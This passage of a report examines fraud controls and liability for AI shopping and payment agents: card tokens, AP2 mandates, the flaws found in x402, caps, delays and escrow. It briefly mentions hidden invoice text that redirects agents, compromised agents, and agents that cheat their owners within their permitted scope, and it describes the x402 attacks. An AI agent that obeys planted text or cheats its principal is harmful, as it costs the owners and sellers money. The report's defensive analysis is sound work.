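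A New York enforcement attorney argued at the panel PYMNTS covered that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions. This is a good starting point for losses caused by hidden text in invoices, since one update can protect every copy of the agent. The rule is harder to apply when instructions are vague. Wagman imagines an agent that books a family holiday within a $5,000 budget but picks the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Either the model misread the request or the user was unclear. Some developers also couldn't pay a large claim, and a free open-source agent may have no company behind it.

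Making banks pay gets victims their money fastest, but banks may respond by refusing all agents. Britain already addresses this problem for licensed companies that start bank transfers on a customer's behalf. If one of those transfers is unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from the company if it was at fault. The company must also carry insurance or a similar guarantee. Regulators could extend this model to agent developers, although it would not cover anyone who runs an unlicensed agent with a shared password.

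Insuring agents is risky because copies of one agent can all fail together. Suppose an insurer covers a million agents for up to £1,000 each and charges £5 a year per agent. If a new trick took £1,000 each from 10% of them in a day, the insurer would owe £100 million, or twenty years of premiums. Even if that happened only once in fifty years, so that premiums more than covered the average loss, the insurer could become insolvent. It would need to cap total claims or buy cover from a larger insurer.

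Liability can also depend on what each party did. Wagman gives the example of the card industry's shift to chips, which moved certain counterfeit losses to whichever party had not adopted the technology. For agents, the developer could pay if the agent sent money to changed bank details without asking, and the bank could pay if it ignored a mismatched name. The owner could bear the first £100 and any loss caused by turning off a safeguard. This would put responsibility for each precaution on the party that can take it most cheaply, but it requires evidence of who was at fault. PYMNTS notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what its owner authorised, so the bank would need the owner's signed mandate.

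Wagman doubts that the companies writing agent payment standards will settle liability themselves, because each would prefer the loss to fall on someone else. The chip rule is a partial exception, since card networks imposed it on banks and shops without waiting for a law. They could do the same for agents that pay by card, but nobody has that kind of power over stablecoin payments between two private wallets.

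## Controls built into the payment system

Card networks can enforce limits by refusing any payment that breaks them. Stablecoin transfers between private wallets have no intermediary that can do this, so any limit has to be built into the wallet or the protocol the two sides use.

### Card tokens and checkout protocols

A card network can attach conditions to the token that stands in for a shopper's card. At checkout, the network checks those conditions and a one-time code before asking the shopper's bank to approve the charge.

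A thief who copies a token tied to one agent can't use it from another program. A token tied to one shop fails everywhere else, and a token tied to an amount limits the loss to that amount. But none of this helps when the agent chose a fraudulent shop, because the network would then issue a token that works at that shop for the price the fraudster asked.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released in September 2025 and have revised since, applies the same idea to a whole checkout:

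1. The agent sends the basket to the shop's server.
2. The shop replies with prices, tax, delivery options and a total.
3. The shopper confirms, and the payment company issues a token limited to that shop, a maximum amount and a short period.
4. The agent passes the token to the shop, which accepts or declines the order and charges the token.

The shop remains the seller, so the usual refund rules apply. But the protocol can protect only orders that use it, and most agent orders now go through shops' own pages.

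### One purchase through Google's AP2

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. AP2 produces signed mandates that accompany a payment, while the money moves by card or another payment rail. The details may change as the FIDO Alliance develops its own specifications from AP2.

Suppose the woman in Ohio buys her running shoes through an agent that uses AP2 as Google first described it:

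1. She asks for size 8 running shoes under $120, delivered by Friday, and signs those conditions. This is the intent mandate.
2. The agent finds a pair for $95, and the shop signs a basket that lists the shoes, the price and the delivery terms.
3. She checks the basket and signs it on her phone, which makes it a cart mandate. If she has left the whole job to the agent, nobody asks her, and the intent mandate has to do instead.
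4. A payment mandate goes to the card network and her bank. It ties the charge to the basket and shows that an agent took part and whether she was present.
5. The shop's payment company gets a token from her wallet provider and charges it.

| Signature | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hers, on the conditions | Someone with her key accepted a $120 limit and a deadline | Whether the agent understood her |
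| The shop's, on the basket | Whoever holds the shop's key offered these shoes for $95 | Whether the shop is genuine and will send them |
| Hers, on the basket | Someone with her key approved this exact purchase | Whether she noticed anything odd about the shop |
| Hers, on the payment | The charge belongs to that basket | Whether the bank ought to allow it |

These records would settle many ordinary disputes. If the shop charged $150, she could produce the $95 basket it had signed. If she denied ordering the shoes, the shop could produce her signature. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes a similar system that shares only the details each party needs. A bank could confirm that $95 was within her limit without reading the rest of her instructions.

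### A valid mandate and a fake shop

Suppose the agent finds the $95 shoes at a copycat site. Anyone can create a signing key, so the copycat signs its basket like any other shop. The price is under $120 and the promised delivery is before Friday. Every check passes, the fraudster collects $95, and the records correctly show that the purchase was within her instructions.

The obvious fix is a narrower mandate. In Acharya's example, a user lets an agent buy up to three units of an item, at $100 each, from one named seller before a set date. A program that controls the wallet then rejects any other purchase. This works well for reordering printer ink, but the user has to choose the seller in advance, which makes the agent less useful for comparing shops. Acharya concedes that an agent can still act badly within its permitted scope and relies on careful drafting to address that risk.

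Monitoring may catch some of what mandates miss. Ogunsusi (2026), in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, tested fraud scoring combined with permission checks on synthetic payments. Together they caught every payment outside an agent's permitted scope, which is unsurprising because the check only compares a payment with a written limit. They caught 72% of compromised agents, meaning genuine agents that an attacker had manipulated or taken over.

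Adding spending history raised the fraud model's F1 score, which balances missed frauds against false alarms, from 52% to 67%, and adding information about the agent raised it only to 69%. The attacks and customers were simulated, so the scores are weak evidence of how many real thefts a bank would catch. The relative size of the gains is more useful than the scores themselves, and it suggests that a bank's knowledge of what its customer normally buys will still matter once every agent carries a mandate.

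### What broke in x402

In an x402 payment, the agent signs a stablecoin transfer and the seller's server checks it before the money moves. The check takes milliseconds, but because collecting the money takes longer, some sellers deliver before they have collected it. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* tested five properties that a sound payment should have and found at least one way to break each.

| Property | What went wrong |
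|---|---|
| Every delivery matches a confirmed payment | Some sellers could deliver faster than their payment service could collect |
| The payment covers the price | Sellers checked a spending limit without reserving the money |
| A payment buys only the item it was signed for | The signature covers the seller and the amount but leaves out the item |
| Each authorisation works once | Simultaneous requests could share one authorisation |
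| Costly work starts only when the money is confirmed or locked | AI services sent answers first and charged afterwards |

In all 100 attempts, the researchers bought an item with a payment signed for a different item at the same price. In 3 of 50 rounds, they got two deliveries for one payment. In another test, on a service built with Thirdweb's software, they sent 50 requests against a spending limit too low to cover them. All 50 got answers, but only four were paid for.

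Hidden reasoning creates a pricing problem that has no complete fix. Many AI models reason before they answer, and the seller pays for that reasoning, but the customer sees only the answer. Suppose two answers have the same length, but one costs the seller 1 cent to produce and the other 9 cents. A price based on the visible answer must be the same for both. At 3 cents, the seller overcharges one customer and undercharges the other, each by a factor of 3. These two factors always multiply to the ratio of the costs, here 9, so any other price makes one of them worse. A customer can exploit this without breaking any rule of the protocol by deliberately asking questions that need a lot of hidden reasoning.

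The sellers bear nearly all of these losses, so this kind of fraud would not appear in buyers' complaints at all. The exception is when someone steals a buyer's spending authorisation, because the thief could spend whatever remains of its limit.

The researchers attacked only their own accounts, so no outsider lost money in the tests. They also found that 331 of the 868 hosts in Coinbase's public catalogue sold several items at the same price. That figure measures how many sellers could be cheated, but it doesn't measure how many have been. There is a little evidence from real use, where one user reported that four of five simultaneous requests had received the same proof of payment.

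The researchers told Coinbase about the flaws in November 2025 and Thirdweb in January 2026. In March, x402's developers partly fixed the problem for payments on the Solana blockchain by keeping a record of recent payments for two minutes so that nobody can reuse them. The researchers also built their own defences, which stopped all the attacks in 500 trials and added about 28 milliseconds to a typical request. They don't prevent item swaps, because fixing that flaw requires changing what the buyer signs.

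The Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo published in 2026, lets an agent lock up a deposit, say $5, before it makes any requests. With each request, the agent signs a new running total, such as 1 cent, then 2 cents, then 3. The seller checks each signature without using the blockchain and collects the last total at the end, and the rest of the deposit goes back to the agent. The deposit assures the seller that the money is there and limits the buyer's loss to $5. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* didn't test this protocol, so the protocol's software may have its own flaws.

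### Caps and delays

Suppose an agent can send bank transfers from an account that holds $5,000, and a criminal takes control of it. The owner notices after 36 hours. Let B be the balance, C the most the agent can send in any 24 hours, T the hours until someone stops it, and D the delay before money can leave for a new payee. If T is at least D, the most the owner can lose is the smaller of B and:

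C × (⌊(T − D)/24⌋ + 1)

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If T is less than D, the owner loses nothing to new payees. With a $200 cap and no delay, the thief takes $200 at once and another $200 a day later. Adding a 24-hour delay lets only one payment go through.

Now suppose that 10,000 copies of the agent share a weakness and the criminal attacks them all in the same minute. The developer notices sooner, because it looks strange for so many agents to add the same payee, and stops them all after two hours.

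| Control | One agent, stopped after 36 hours | 10,000 agents, stopped after 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $50 million |
| $200 daily cap | $400 | $2 million |
| 24-hour delay for new payees | $5,000 | $0 |
| Both | $200 | $0 |

Without a cap, the delay doesn't protect the single owner, because the thief can wait. In the mass attack, the thief still gets $2 million despite the cap, since software can spend a day's allowance in seconds and stopping it two hours later is too late. A developer or bank could also cap the total that all agents send to one new payee. At $50,000 a day, the thief would need 40 accounts to collect the $2 million, and money mules are hard to recruit.

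A cap works only if the thief can't change it. If the agent's own software enforces the cap, anyone who controls the software can change it. The cap can also be lost when the software is rewritten, as a rule was when Bankr's developers rewrote theirs. The bank, the card network or a program on the blockchain should enforce the cap instead.

Many shoppers would also set caps lower than what agents spend. In a payment company's survey described by The Paypers, 44.3% of respondents would limit an agent to €100 or less, and only 6% would let it spend more than €500. Yet Meta says purchases through its Muse agent averaged over $200, according to Birch's *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (2026). Muse users are probably less cautious than the survey respondents. If Muse users set the cap at $500 to leave room for larger orders, the mass attack would take $5 million.

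Among earlier payment systems, the best evidence for caps is that PayPal's loss rate rose after it raised the limit for unverified users. The evidence for delays is thinner. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Refund rules for deceived customers changed in the same month, so the national totals can't show what the delays achieved.

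### Name checks, escrow and refunds

A name check compares the payee's name with the name on the receiving account. It works well against the bakery's fake invoice, because the new bank details belong to someone other than the flour supplier. But when the names don't match, the system has to hold the payment until a person reviews it.

Britain's six largest banking groups had introduced checks that compare the payee's name with the name on the account by mid-2020. UK Finance nevertheless reported that losses to authorised push payment fraud rose 39% in 2021, to £583.2 million. Losses might have risen further without the checks, but many of these frauds don't depend on a false name. A victim who believes in a fake investment will pay the company whose name is on the account. A copycat shop with a company account in its own name would also pass the check.

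In escrow, a third party holds the money until the buyer gets what they paid for. This is the most direct protection against the fake shoe shop, because the buyer would get the $95 back when no shoes arrived. Somebody still has to judge disputes, since the fraudster could send a worthless parcel. Honest shops also have to wait for their money. A fake shop might refuse escrow, which would be a useful warning if most real shops accepted it. Few shops would accept it now, because card disputes already give buyers much of the same protection.

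Refunds repay the victim, but the thief keeps the money unless someone recovers it. Small projects such as x402r and PayCrow have begun to offer refunds or escrow for x402 payments.

### What six banks asked for

On September 22, 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published a joint report. The Russian technology site iXBT.com gives its title as *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce* and lists its five principles: transparency, security, privacy and data protection, consumer choice, and systems that work together.

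According to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), banks want to discuss with policymakers whether to require disclosure when an agent takes part in a transaction. They also object to agents that ask for customers' card details and type them into websites, or that steer customers toward payment methods with weaker protection. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) adds that the banks want a record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave the agent, and what happened before and after the payment.

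Card tokens already answer the complaint about card details, because an agent can type a token into a shop's ordinary checkout. Mandates could supply most of the audit trail. Banks would gain from both, since the record would help them show that a customer had authorised a disputed payment. Banks also lose business when an agent chooses a stablecoin over a card, but the warning about weaker protection could still be right.

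Principles are not binding, however. Pizzolato (2026) points out in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that payment companies and fintechs were already pressing ahead with the technology. A bank can also act alone, as several American banks have. PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that Royal Bank of Canada decided in October to keep outside personal agents out of its online banking. This prevents fraud through those agents at that bank, but it also prevents all legitimate use of them there.

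### Payments of a few cents

The strongest objection to all these controls is that they would make very small payments impractical. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* quotes Mastercard's product chief, Jorn Lambert, who expects agents to trade services in "very high volumes, very small values". Nobody will wait a day or scan a fingerprint to buy a web page for one cent, and an ordinary card fee would be thirty times the price. Even the x402 researchers' defences add about 0.2 cents to each settlement, a fifth of the typical one-cent price for AI services on x402.

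This is a good argument against checking each payment separately, but a much weaker one against limits on the total. If an agent makes 500 one-cent payments in a session and settles once, an extra 0.2 cents adds 0.0004 cents per payment. A daily cap of $5 per agent would allow all 500 payments and limit the loss from 10,000 compromised agents to $50,000 a day. A wallet could also pay new sellers a few cents immediately and delay only larger sums.

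Small payments still need care because thieves can steal a little from many people, and few victims will complain about five cents. Banks and wallet providers would have to look for the pattern across accounts. Fees are a cost, but they also discourage fake activity.

### Controls against each form of fraud

The entries in this table are judgements, because no one has published fraud rates for agents with and without each control. The entries are for controls enforced by someone other than the agent.

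| Control | Theft from the principal | Deceiving the agent | Fake offers and fake activity | Cheating by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited card token | Makes a copied token nearly useless | Caps the loss | Little effect: a fake shop gets a valid token | Caps the loss |
| Signed mandate | Blocks payments outside its terms | Blocks payments outside its terms | None if the offer fits the terms | Blocks payments outside its terms; leaves evidence |
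| Checkout protocol | Keeps the card number from the shop | Shopper can check the final total | Little effect unless someone vets the shops | Shopper can check the final total |
| Spending cap | Caps the loss | Caps the loss | Caps each buyer's loss; no effect on fake activity | Caps the loss |
| Delay for new payees | Strong if someone notices in time | Strong if someone notices in time | Weak, since buyers expect to wait for delivery | Strong if someone notices in time |
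| Name check | Catches some diverted transfers | Good against changed bank details | None if the seller uses its own name | Little effect |
| Escrow | Little effect if the thief can confirm delivery | Returns the money if nothing arrives | Strong against sellers who never deliver | Little effect |
| Refund | Repays the victim | Repays the victim if the rules cover agents | Repays buyers; no effect on fake activity | Depends on who is liable |
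| Fee on each payment | None | None | Makes fake activity cost more | None |
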